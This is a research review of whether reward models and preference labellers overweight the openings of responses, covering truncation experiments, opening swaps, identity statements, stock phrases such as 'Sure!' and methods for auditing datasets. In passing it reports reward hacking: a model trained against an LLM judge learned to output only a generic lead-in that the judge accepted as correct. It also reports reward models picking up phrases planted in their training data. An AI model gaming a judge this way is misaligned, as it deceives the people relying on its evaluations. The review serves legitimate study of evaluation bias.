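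This is closer to a real truncation test because the training and test pairs come from the same dataset. The main text describes cutting the training responses, and the note to the results describes evaluation on truncated versions, so the test responses were probably cut too. If they weren't, the results would again measure how much a model can learn from openings, not how well an opening predicts its own label. Qi and colleagues also cut Skywork responses and scored them with the implicit reward of a model already trained by DPO. The scores agreed with the labels more often as more text was included, but agreement was already high with only the early part.

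As responses were cut shorter, prediction accuracy at first fell less for truthfulness than for the other qualities. Accuracy for truthfulness was 85% with the full response, 81% with the first fifth and 64% with the first tenth. For instruction-following, it fell from 91% with the full response to 74% with the first fifth. It seems odd that so little text would be enough to judge whether a response is true, since a false claim can appear anywhere.

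The opening may predict the label because it reveals which model wrote the response. Some of the 17 models behind UltraFeedback were much stronger than others. If the stronger ones had recognisable ways of starting, a reward model could learn to identify them within a sentence or two and predict that their responses would be more truthful. The opening would then predict the label without containing the evidence for it, even if GPT-4 had read every response to the end and judged it properly. Comparing the reward model's accuracy on pairs from the same model with its accuracy on pairs from different models would show how much this matters.

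### Finishing a response from its opening

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, took a different approach. Instead of scoring the opening by itself, they had a language model write several continuations from it and looked at how good the finished responses were. They define the quality of an opening $y_{\le k}$, the first $k$ tokens of a response, as

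$$Q(y_{\le k}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{>k} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le k})}\big[\,r(x,\; y_{\le k} \oplus y_{>k})\,\big]$$

where $y_{>k}$ is a continuation written by the policy $\pi$, the symbol $\oplus$ joins the two parts, and $r$ is the reward for the finished response. In words, $Q$ is the average reward of the responses that a given writer would produce from that opening.

One of their examples is a request to explain how solar panels work. An opening about cells that absorb sunlight during the day can lead to many good answers. After an opening about cells that "discharge mystical energy absorbed from moonbeams", the writer must either continue the nonsense or retract it, and neither is likely to receive a high reward. The first opening therefore has a higher $Q$, and the difference includes each opening's effect on the text that follows.

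Xiao and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback training set and cut both responses after the same number of tokens. Two models, Zephyr and a version of Llama 3 8B, wrote the continuations, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored the results. For each cut point, Xiao and colleagues calculated the average gap between chosen and rejected openings:

$$\Delta Q(k) = Q(y_{w,\le k}) - Q(y_{l,\le k})$$

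The gap appears very early and widens as the openings get longer, but by less with each extra token, until it almost stops growing. Xiao and colleagues infer that most of the difference in reward between the two responses arises in the early tokens.

This is better evidence that openings are informative than the results of Qi and colleagues, because the same model finishes both responses. If a strong model wrote the chosen response and a weak one wrote the rejected response, that difference in ability can affect the new continuations only through the openings. A lasting gap in scores therefore means that the better opening led to a better-scoring response.

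There are two reasons for caution, though. ArmoRM scores the opening and continuation together, so if it overweights openings, that alone will make the gap appear early. Some of the flattening may also occur because short responses end before the later cut points. The "opening" is then the entire response, and a later cut can't change it.

In a second check, Xiao and colleagues cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, had a model finish it, and tested whether ArmoRM still ranked the two responses in the same order. It did in 91.4% of cases with Zephyr and UltraFeedback, and in 93.8% and 98.5% of cases in two datasets with responses by Llama 3 8B Instruct. The cuts were mild, since a 300-token response paired with a 250-token one keeps five-sixths of its text. The high figures therefore show that the tail of a longer response rarely affects the ranking, but they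 don't show that the first few sentences determine it. ArmoRM had also supplied the labels for the dataset with 98.5%, so both rankings came from the same model, while a weaker reward model had labelled the dataset with 93.8%.

The order of the two responses changed more often when they were close in quality. In three datasets built with Llama 3 8B models, the average reward gaps were 0.006, 0.023 and 0.029, and the order stayed the same in 93.8%, 98.5% and 98.9% of cases, respectively. Giving the opening too much weight is also most likely to distort the label in these close pairs.

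### Why predictability doesn't prove bias

Openings can predict labels even when the judge has no prefix bias. To calculate how well, suppose a judge reads both responses in full and gives their first and second halves equal weight. Let $d_1$ be response A's lead over response B in the first half and $d_2$ its lead in the second. Assume both leads are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The judge prefers A whenever $d_1 + d_2$ is positive, and someone who sees only the first halves guesses A whenever $d_1$ is positive.

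The guess is right when $d_1$ and $d_1 + d_2$ have the same sign. The correlation between these two quantities is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(d_1,\, d_1 + d_2)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(d_1)\operatorname{Var}(d_1 + d_2)}} = \frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

and for two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation $r$, the probability of having the same sign is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

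If the halves are independent ($\rho = 0$), $r$ is 0.71 and the first half predicts the label 75% of the time. If they correlate at 0.8, as they might when one writer is consistently better than the other, $r$ is 0.95 and accuracy rises to about 90%. The judge has no bias in either case, and by symmetry the second half predicts the label as well as the first.

Suppose instead that the halves are independent and a biased judge gives the first half three times as much weight as the second. The correlation between $d_1$ and $3d_1 + d_2$ is $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95 as before, so the first half still predicts about 90% of labels. A truncation test on the first half therefore can't distinguish this judge from the unbiased judge in the correlated case.

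Testing the second half would distinguish the two judges, since it predicts 90% of the unbiased judge's labels but only 60% of the biased judge's. The experiments by Qi and colleagues don't include this comparison. But even a large difference between the halves wouldn't prove bias. An unbiased judge would produce the same 90% and 60% if first halves varied three times as much in quality as second halves, perhaps because most writers answer the question at the start and then elaborate. To tell whether judges give the opening more weight or openings simply differ more in quality, researchers have to change the opening while keeping the rest fixed.

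The calculation also works for shorter openings. Suppose that A's lead builds up evenly along the response, with one component that is constant throughout and another that varies independently from passage to passage. The lead over the first fraction $f$ of the text then correlates with the total lead at

$$r_f = \sqrt{\frac{f(1+c)}{1+cf}}, \qquad c = \frac{2\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is still the correlation between the two halves. The next table compares the resulting accuracies for an unbiased judge with those of the UltraFeedback reward models.

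| Share of text kept | Unbiased judge, independent halves | Unbiased judge, halves correlated at 0.8 | UltraFeedback reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 88% |
| 40% | 72% | 88% | 87% |
| 30% | 68% | 85% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 65% | 81% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 75% | 70.5% |

The last two columns make the calculation look like a better fit than it is. The value of 0.8 is only an illustration, and the calculation reaches 100% with the full text, while the reward models reached 88%. If random error accounts for that shortfall, the calculation gives about 84% for half the text and 73% for a tenth. The reward models did a little better than that with half and a little worse with a tenth. Perhaps the first half of a response contains more than its share of the signal, or perhaps a small reward model can't make much use of the second half. Consistent writers and an unbiased judge could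 produce 70% accuracy from a tenth of the text even if quality were spread evenly, so that accuracy isn't strong evidence that early tokens are special.

### Scoring unfinished responses

Several papers have measured how closely a reward model's score for an unfinished response matches its score for the complete one, usually to find out whether a system can abandon weak drafts early. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and ArmoRM's scores for the first 100 tokens correlated with its final scores at 0.81. By the arcsine formula, the response with the higher score at 100 tokens would also have the higher final score in about 80% of pairs. The correlation is raised by responses shorter than 100 tokens, whose two scores were identical. It also appears to pool responses to different prompts, so it would be higher if some prompts get high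 scores whatever the response. Such differences between prompts wouldn't help predict which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) used 50 prompts from Anthropic's HH data and scored responses after each block of tokens. The correlation between these partial scores and the final score rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84, which means about 71% of pairs were in their final order after one block and 92% after three.

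*TreeBoN* (2024), by contrast, found that scores fluctuated widely from sentence to sentence in responses to 100 prompts, so a response with a low early score could still finish with a high one. Reward models are normally trained on complete responses, so they may give an unfinished one a low score simply because it is unfinished.

None of these papers compares the early score with a human label. The same reward model produces both the early score and the score for the full response, and if it based its scores only on the first sentence, the two would match almost perfectly. A high correlation would therefore be expected if openings are informative, but also if the reward model has severe prefix bias.

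### Refusals, mathematics and code

How much an opening reveals should depend on the task. If a prompt asks for something dangerous, and one response opens with a refusal and the other with instructions, the first few words show which is safer. This may be why training on a quarter of each response lowered the Skywork model's Safety score by only two points but its Chat score by 21. However, the UltraFeedback and RLHFlow models lost more than six points on Safety.

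Labels should be harder to predict from the opening in mathematics, because the final answer can decide the label. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that truncating two responses early may not preserve their ranking in such tasks. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a triangle is inscribed in a circle with side $AB$ as a diameter and an angle of 14° at $A$, and the task is to find the angle at $B$. Both solutions start from the fact that a triangle inscribed on a diameter has a right angle. The good one places it at $C$ and gets 76°, while the bad one places it at $B$ and answers 90°. Someone who read only the shared opening fact would have no mathematical reason to prefer either solution.

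*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested how early a model can give the right answer. The researchers had Qwen 2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, work through 200 school-level word problems from GSM8K and interrupted it after each step to ask for its final answer. After the first step, it could give the right answer to fewer than 4% of the problems it eventually solved. Accuracy then rose gradually with each step.

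A first step can be informative without containing the answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's first step led to a wrong answer, its final answer was usually wrong too, and that models recovered less often on harder problems. In the models tested, the first step closely resembled the final conclusion, so it was more like a first attempt at the whole problem than an opening sentence. Difficulty explains some of the link, because hard problems produce both bad first steps and wrong answers. But difficulty wouldn't help predict a preference label, because both responses in a pair address the same problem.

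*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that the first few tokens of reasoning were enough to predict whether the model would succeed, even after controlling for difficulty. It used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Annotators and reward models see only the text, which may contain much less of this information. Scores on the text itself do provide some evidence, though. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025), the reward after 32 tokens correlated with the full reward at about 0.78, and the paper estimates that roughly a fifth of candidates ended up in the wrong order.

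Code can be an even clearer case than mathematics. Each code pair in RewardBench sets a correct program against one with a bug. If the two programs are identical up to the bug, an opening that ends before the bug can't predict the label. The Reasoning scores reported by Qi and colleagues can't be used to test this, or the expectation about mathematics, because their reward models were given the complete solutions. A direct test would cut the solutions at several points and count how often a reward model still scores the correct one higher.

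## How a reward model's score changes when only the opening changes

Truncation tests can't tell an informative opening from an overweighted one. An opening swap can, because it keeps the continuation fixed. If $p$ and $p'$ are two openings and $c$ is the continuation, the swap measures

$$\Delta = r(x,\, p \oplus c) - r(x,\, p' \oplus c)$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two parts. The writer, the facts and the length of the continuation are the same in both terms, so only the opening can have caused a difference. It may do so directly, or by changing how the reward model treats the text that follows.

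Interpreting a change in score requires judging how much the new opening should matter. If one opening gives the right answer and the other a wrong one, the scores should differ. Researchers have therefore mostly used openings that add nothing to the answer.

### An identity statement before the same answer

Kumar and colleagues put "I am a woman.", "I am a man." or nothing in front of a response. For race they used "I am black.", "I am white." and "I am hispanic." Their reward models have an unusual input format. Most reward models score one response at a time, but these read the prompt and both responses together, in a template $T(q, a_1, a_2)$, and output a number $S$. To compare two responses, the researchers ran the model on both orders:

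$$M(q, a_1, a_2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S(T(q,a_1,a_2)) > S(T(q,a_2,a_1)) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A value of 1 means that the model favours $a_1$. Two measures follow from this. *Auto-influence* compares a response with itself under two different openings. Over a set $D_u$ of prompts $q$ and responses $a$, the win rate of opening $p_1$ over $p_2$ and its deviation from an even split are

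$$w(p_1,p_2) = \frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{q,a} M(q,\; p_1 + a,\; p_2 + a), \qquad \omega = w - 0.5$$

*Cross-influence* uses pairs of different responses, where $a_1$ is the one with the better label. It is the change in accuracy when $p_1$ goes on the better response and $p_2$ on the worse one:

$$\alpha(p_1,p_2) = \text{acc}(p_1,p_2) - \text{acc}(\varnothing,\varnothing)$$

Here $\varnothing$ means no added opening. Both measures should be close to zero.

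The most detailed results are for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model that Kumar and colleagues trained on SHP's legal advice forum. Without any added openings, it picked the better comment in about 79.1% of pairs.

| First opening | Second opening | Win rate of the first on identical answers | Change in accuracy with the first on the better answer, the second on the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | none | 98.8% | +9.0 points |
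| none | woman | 1.2% | −18.0 points |
| man | none | 93.0% | +1.6 points |
| none | man | 7.0% | −3.7 points |
| woman | man | 90.5% | +5.8 points |
| man | woman | 9.5% | −9.2 points |

For "I am a woman." against no opening, the paper reports $\omega = 0.4884$, so the win rate is $0.5 + 0.4884$, or 98.8%. In the second row, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 61.1% when only the worse comment had the statement ($\alpha = -17.96$ points). When both comments had the same statement, accuracy changed by less than half a point. The model can therefore still compare comments that contain the statement, but the statement does harm when only one comment has it.

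The win rate measures how consistently an opening raises the score, not by how much. An opening that always added a hundredth of a point would win every comparison between otherwise identical answers, but would almost never change which of two different answers scored higher. "I am a man." is fairly close to this. It beat no opening nearly as often as "I am a woman." did, but when added to the worse answer, it lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, compared with 18 for "I am a woman."

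A rough estimate of the two effects assumes that the better answer's lead in score is normally distributed across pairs and that a statement shifts it by a fixed amount. An accuracy of 79.1% then means that the average lead is 0.81 standard deviations. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse answer lowered accuracy to 61.1% and the average lead to 0.28, a shift of 0.53. Adding it to the better answer shifted the lead by 0.37. The statement has no legal content, but it shifted the lead by roughly half the original average. For "I am a man." the shifts were 0.12 on the worse answer and 0.06 on the better one.

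Statements about race had a similar effect. Adding "I am black." to the start of a response raised its score in 99.4% of cases, and adding "I am white." raised it in 90.6%. When added to the worse answer, "I am black." reduced the reward model's accuracy by 15.2 points and "I am white." reduced it by 4.7 points.

### Where the preference comes from

Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with seven base models, all trained on the legal advice data. The table gives the average size of the deviations, ignoring their direction.

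| Base model | Accuracy | Win-rate deviation, gender | Accuracy deviation, gender | Win-rate deviation, race | Accuracy deviation, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M | 70.6% | 0.439 | 4.2 points | 0.322 | 2.4 points |
| Flan-T5 Large | 79.5% | 0.479 | 11.0 points | 0.484 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-J 6B | 79.5% | 0.417 | 13.9 points | 0.380 | 12.5 points |
| Falcon 7B | 79.4% | 0.364 | 6.2 points | 0.333 | 6.9 points |
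| Llama 7B | 79.1% | 0.454 | 9.6 points | 0.409 | 11.8 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.1% | 0.441 | 5.3 points | 0.366 | 5.4 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.9% | 0.374 | 5.8 points | 0.335 | 7.7 points |

The accuracy figures understate the effect. For Llama 2 7B, the reported average of 5.3 points can be reproduced only by including cases where both answers have the same opening, for which the deviation is close to zero by design. Without those cases, the average is 7.9 points. Kumar and colleagues suggest that larger models resist the bias better, but the table only partly supports this, because Llama 2 13B has smaller win-rate deviations than Llama 2 7B but slightly larger accuracy deviations.

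The effect also appeared on three other SHP forums. It was generally smaller on the human resources forum, but starting the better answer with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman." reduced Llama 2 7B's accuracy to 47%, which is below chance.

On all the SHP forums, reward models favoured "woman" over both "man" and no opening, and they tended to rank "black" first, then "hispanic", then "white", with no opening last. Models trained on Anthropic's HH data instead favoured no opening in the gender comparisons, and for race they ranked it roughly level with "white" and ahead of "black" and "hispanic". Kumar and colleagues point out that language models wrote the HH responses, so a personal statement looks out of place there. Adding one still changed accuracy by around 10% on average over the full dataset, though by much less on the harmlessness part.

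This reversal is good evidence that the preference comes mainly from the training data, because the base models and the method were the same. A second comparison supports this. Kumar and colleagues prompted six of the base models, before any preference training, to choose the better of two responses, and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. They left out the seventh, OPT 350M, because of its low accuracy. The six models had different preferences. For example, Flan-T5 Large strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon 7B did the opposite. After training on SHP, the models converged on similar preferences. The base models answered with a token and the reward models with a score, but that change of format wouldn't obviously make the preferences of six different models converge.

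This result may not reflect a preference among Reddit voters for comments by women. Nobody seems to have counted how often such statements occur in the SHP comments or checked how voters treated them. Perhaps good comments on a legal forum often start with a relevant fact about the writer, such as "I am a lawyer", and the reward model learned to give higher scores to anything that starts with "I am". This would explain why every statement scored higher than no opening on SHP, but not why "woman" scored higher than "man". Testing "I am a cyclist." as an opening would help check this explanation.

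Other experiments show how easily a reward model can pick up a phrase from its data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) planted a flattering phrase in part of a preference dataset. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the result generally did worst on natural examples, particularly when the contamination was heavy. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) used a similar design with agreeing phrases such as "Yes, you are correct". In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added pairs that favoured lists, making up only 0.7% of the data. A reward model then chose the version with a list 77.5% of the time, up from 51%. This last experiment tested lists rather than openings, but there is no clear reason why a stock first phrase would be harder to learn.

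### Whether the effect belongs to the opening

The statements in this test are artificial, and the base models are old by the standards of late 2026. A more basic problem is that Kumar and colleagues never put the same statement at the end of a response, leaving suffixes to future work. "I am a woman." might raise the score just as much there, in which case the bias would be towards the statement regardless of its position.

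The toy model from the first section shows why this matters. When the continuation is fixed, the lead from a new opening is $w_o d$, where $d$ is how good the reward model takes the sentence to be and $w_o$ is the weight it gives to openings. A swap measures only the product. A large result may come from a heavy weight on openings or from too high a value for this particular sentence. Moving the sentence to the end would give $w_c d$, and the ratio of the two results would be

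$$\frac{w_o d}{w_c d} = \frac{w_o}{w_c}$$

which is the quantity that defines prefix bias, provided the sentence deserves the same credit in both places.

An experiment on advertising illustrates how that condition can fail. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 258 conversations, each with a fixed answer and a matching advertisement, and placed the advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People then compared all six pairs of placements, once with the advertisement labelled as sponsored and once without a label. They tended to like a version less overall when its placement made the advertisement easier to notice, and labelling the advertisement shifted their preference towards placing it at the end. But an advertisement at the front delays the answer, which is a good reason to rate the response lower. An identity statement also delays the answer, but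 only by four words.

Ai and colleagues also gave the comparisons to eight language models as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models' preferences about ad placement differed systematically from people's, and even the most stable judges reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two versions swapped positions. An experiment with the same design but an uninformative sentence instead of an advertisement would test prefix bias much better than any opening swap so far.

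The effect of a new opening is easier to interpret alongside the effect of a small edit anywhere in the response. Wu and colleagues paraphrased prompts and responses, aiming to preserve their meaning, and the accuracy of a conventionally trained reward model fell by 5 to 12 points, depending on the type of task. Some of the score change after a new opening may come from this general sensitivity to wording. That can't easily explain the identity results, though, because random sensitivity wouldn't favour the same statement in 98.8% of cases.

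### "Sure!" and other opening phrases

Chatbots often begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here are", so this is a more realistic opening to test. Zhang and colleagues collected responses that contained a given feature, removed it, and had seven judges and reward models compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each feature and counted a tie as half a win.

| Judge or reward model | Win rate with an affirmative opening | Win rate with exclamation marks |
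|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 85.0% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | 59.5% | 28.5% |
| Pairwise model (Llama 3 8B) | 47.8% | 64.3% |
| OffsetBias | 30.5% | 38.0% |
| ArmoRM | 28.5% | 34.5% |
| Zephyr (trained by DPO) | 21.0% | 72.0% |

With 200 pairs, a win rate within about seven points of 50% could easily be chance. Only the pairwise model's result for affirmative openings is in that range. In three of the other six results the model favoured the opening, and in three it disfavoured it. Zhang and colleagues mostly describe a model as biased when it favours a feature, but their standard for an unbiased model is a win rate close to 50%. By that standard, Zephyr's 21% is as clear a bias as 79% would be.

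Xiao and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM to score finished responses in the truncation experiments, where one worry was that it might overweight openings. The 28.5% figure shows that ArmoRM does lower its score for a stock opening phrase. Like the identity results, this figure gives little indication of how much the score drops.

Affirmative openings are slightly more common in the responses people prefer. In about 50,000 comparisons from LMSYS Arena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers, 7.3% of the preferred responses had one, compared with 6.5% of the others. This is only a correlation. In UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, affirmative openings were less common in the preferred responses (10.9%) than in the others (11.7%). That is surprising given how strongly GPT-4 Turbo favoured such openings in direct comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback is less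 biased towards format because GPT-4 had to rate specific qualities, such as truthfulness, instead of giving a general preference. However, the two results come from different versions of GPT-4, and only the direct comparisons held the rest of the response fixed.

When Zhang and colleagues removed exclamation marks from responses and changed nothing else, FsfairX usually scored the responses higher. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), however, lists exclamation marks, "as in 'Sure!'", among the features that reward models can favour. On RewardBench, FsfairX was right in 91% of pairs when the better response had more exclamation marks and in 71% when it had fewer. This correlation suggests that FsfairX favours exclamation marks, but it is misleading, probably because the two groups of pairs differ in other ways,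 such as length or subject.

Shinoda and colleagues also give a pair of responses to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One begins "Sure! Here is a detailed explanation", uses bold text and several paragraphs, and invents an "autumn hormone". The other correctly explains the loss of chlorophyll in two sentences. FsfairX scored the invented explanation higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.0156 means a 50.4% chance of being preferred, which is almost even. Because the responses also differ in length and formatting, the pair can't isolate the effect of "Sure!", though the test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that its exclamation mark lowered the score.

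Phrases that announce reasoning can also raise scores. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that decide whether a response matches a reference answer. When they trained a model with such a judge, the model ended up writing only a generic lead-in, because the judge kept accepting it as correct. On one general-knowledge benchmark, Llama 3 70B accepted these lead-ins 60% to 73% of the time and GPT-4o up to 29% of the time, while OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted very few.

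For Llama 3 70B the wording hardly mattered, since it accepted a single blank space just as readily. GPT-4o accepted the English lead-ins much more often than punctuation marks, so for that model the suggestion of reasoning seems to have helped. Because the opening was the whole response, the experiment shows that a judge can give credit for a lead-in with no solution after it. It didn't test whether the same lead-in would outweigh a bad solution that followed.

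### Asch's experiment with chatbots

Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an adaptation of Asch's experiment on the order of character traits. Each of 200 pairs described two job candidates with the same six adjectives, three positive and three negative, with the positive words first in one description and last in the other.

In one version, the chatbots saw both candidates and had to choose whom to interview. GPT-4o chose the candidate whose positive traits came first in 65.5% of cases and the other in 31%. Gemini chose each candidate in 47.5% of cases. Claude always refused to choose, pointing out that the candidates had the same characteristics.

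In the other version, the models rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Claude usually gave both candidates the same rating, but when the ratings differed, all three models tended to rate the candidate whose negative traits came first higher. Gemini did this in 59% of pairs and the reverse in 1.5%. The figures were 23% and 9.5% for GPT-4o, and 17.5% and 5% for Claude. Positive traits had more influence when they came last, a recency effect.

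GPT-4o therefore showed primacy when it compared two descriptions and recency when it rated one at a time. The separate ratings are closer to Asch's main experiment, in which different people heard the two orders and most showed primacy. They are also closer to most reward models, which score each response alone. Hämäläinen suggests that recency may come from training to predict the next token, which could give nearby words more influence. The result cannot be applied directly to reward models, because the chatbots had no preference-scoring head and a list of adjectives has no argument for a reader to follow. But it is evidence against the assumption that language models inherit primacy from the people who wrote their training data.

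### How the score is read from the last token

The structure of a reward model might seem to settle whether openings get too much weight. In the standard design, which Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *You Only Judge Once*, a language model processes the prompt and response, and a small added layer turns its final internal state into a score:

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_T$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_T$ is a list of numbers, often thousands, that represents the last token $T$ together with its context, and $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of learned weights of the same length. Under causal attention, each token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. The score therefore comes from the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole response.

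The score depends on the opening to the extent that information from the opening reaches $\mathbf{h}_T$. Attention layers carry this information. In one layer, the last token receives a weighted average

$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the information that token $i$ offers, $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{k}_i$ are learned lists of length $d$, and their match determines the attention weight $\alpha_i$. The weights add up to 1, but the formula doesn't say which tokens get the large ones. Suppose a good opening offers a value of +2 and a bad continuation offers −1. If the opening gets 20% of the attention, the total is $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$. If it gets half, the total is $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$, and a bad response looks good. Training can produce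 either.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the last token's attention weights to divide a reward among the tokens of a response. Measuring prefix bias by adding up these weights over the opening could underestimate it. Real models have dozens of layers, and by the later ones, the tokens of the continuation already contain information from the opening. The opening can therefore strongly affect the score even if the last token's attention weights on it are small.

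Theory gives some reason to expect early tokens to have an influence. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that under causal attention, the influence of the earliest tokens grows with each layer, because they affect later tokens both directly and through all the tokens in between. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for how each token keeps part of its own state from layer to layer and how the model encodes the distance between tokens. These three effects compete, and the result is often a U-shape, with the most influence at both ends of the input.

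For a reward model, however, the input starts with the prompt. The opening of the response comes in the middle, or may come near the end after a long conversation. A built-in advantage for the earliest tokens would mostly benefit the prompt, which is the same for both responses. So these results give no reason to expect a heavy weight on the opening of the response, and a U-shape would favour its last words.

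Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, concludes that discriminative reward models focus disproportionately on later tokens. Zang trained a reward model on HH, divided each prompt and response into ten equal stretches, and masked them one after another from the front. Accuracy stayed stable at first and dropped sharply only after 80% of the text was masked. When the model ranked a pair wrongly, its attention also tended to jump in the later stretches.

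The late drop in accuracy under masking is only limited evidence that the opening doesn't dominate the score, because the masked text includes the prompt, and HH prompts can be whole conversations. If the prompt took up half of the text, masking the first 80% would remove 60% of the response, and if it took up four-fifths, masking would remove none of it. Even in the first case, the test would show only that the remaining text is enough to rank most pairs. Qi and colleagues found that the first half of responses was also enough to rank most pairs, and both results are possible if the signal is spread throughout the response.

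A reward model's score can also recover after falling during the opening. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trained a reward model to give coherent scores after every token and tested it on a question about the capital of Italy. For the answer "It is Rome", the score fell during the filler words and rose sharply once "Rome" appeared, but the one-word answer "Rome" still got the highest final score.

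## How to test a preference dataset for overweighted openings

Published experiments that swap a response's opening show how reward models react to the new opening, but not whether labellers gave openings too much weight. Anyone with a preference dataset can check the labels in four steps, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. Researchers have run only part of step 1 on preference data. Steps 2 and 3 are proposals based on established methods, and nobody appears to have applied either to the openings of responses. Step 4 repeats the other tests on subsets of the data and is also mostly a proposal.

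### Step 1: predict the label from different parts

A partial-input baseline is a model that predicts a label from only part of the input. The method became well known in 2018 through work on natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. For a large dataset called SNLI, crowdworkers read photo captions, which served as premises, and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of the labels right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common one, even though the correct label depends on the caption, which the classifier was not given.

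The crowdworkers' word choices had revealed the labels. They often used words like "nobody" and "no" in contradictions, and general words like "animal" and "outdoors" in implied sentences. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) applied the same test to ten datasets. On six of them, it predicted the labels more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

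In SNLI, the hypothesis alone shouldn't predict the label, so a good score from it reveals a flaw in the data. A good score from the opening of a response is weaker evidence of a flaw in preference labels, because the opening should help predict which response is better. Its score is only informative when compared with the scores of other parts of the response.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to train a new model from scratch on only one part of each input and test it on examples cut down to the same part. For a preference dataset, an auditor could train one model on the first 50 tokens of both responses, another on the last 50, and a third on a random 50 from in between, always including the prompt. The auditor could also train a model on the full responses and another on only their lengths, for comparison.

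Taking the same number of tokens from both responses hides which one is longer. If the auditor leaves out pairs with a response under 150 tokens, the opening, ending and random stretches don't overlap. All pairs for a given prompt should go into the same set, either training or test, so that the model isn't tested on responses from its training data. Qi and colleagues trained models on openings but not on endings or random stretches, so the most useful comparison is still missing.

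If the opening predicts the label best, annotators may be overweighting it, but openings may also differ more in quality than other parts of the response, or may be easier for a small model to use than text that starts mid-sentence. This step can't separate these explanations, but it takes little compute, and a strong bias towards openings would be less likely if all parts predicted the label about equally well.

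Finding no effect wouldn't rule out bias, though. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Only the combination revealed the label, so a model that saw just one sentence could do no better than chance. The real data shows a similar pattern, since a model that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% right, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. In preference data, annotators might read a continuation more generously after a confident opening, as Asch's listeners did with character traits. Testing the opening and the continuation separately could miss much of this effect.

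A high score for a model that sees only the openings does not prove that judges ignored the rest of each response. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that simple models could mostly solve from one part and edited the other part by hand so that the correct label changed. A model trained on the full, flawed dataset gave the new label in about three quarters of the 600 edited examples. It did worst when the edit turned a neutral pair into an implication, getting only 42% of those right. The model had learned to use both parts even though one was often enough. Annotators may likewise have read whole responses even if their labels can be predicted from the openings.

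### Measuring the signal in bits

Accuracy counts a hesitant correct prediction the same as a confident one. *Usable information* also takes confidence into account, and Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use it to measure how hard a dataset is for a given kind of model. It is the difference between two quantities:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

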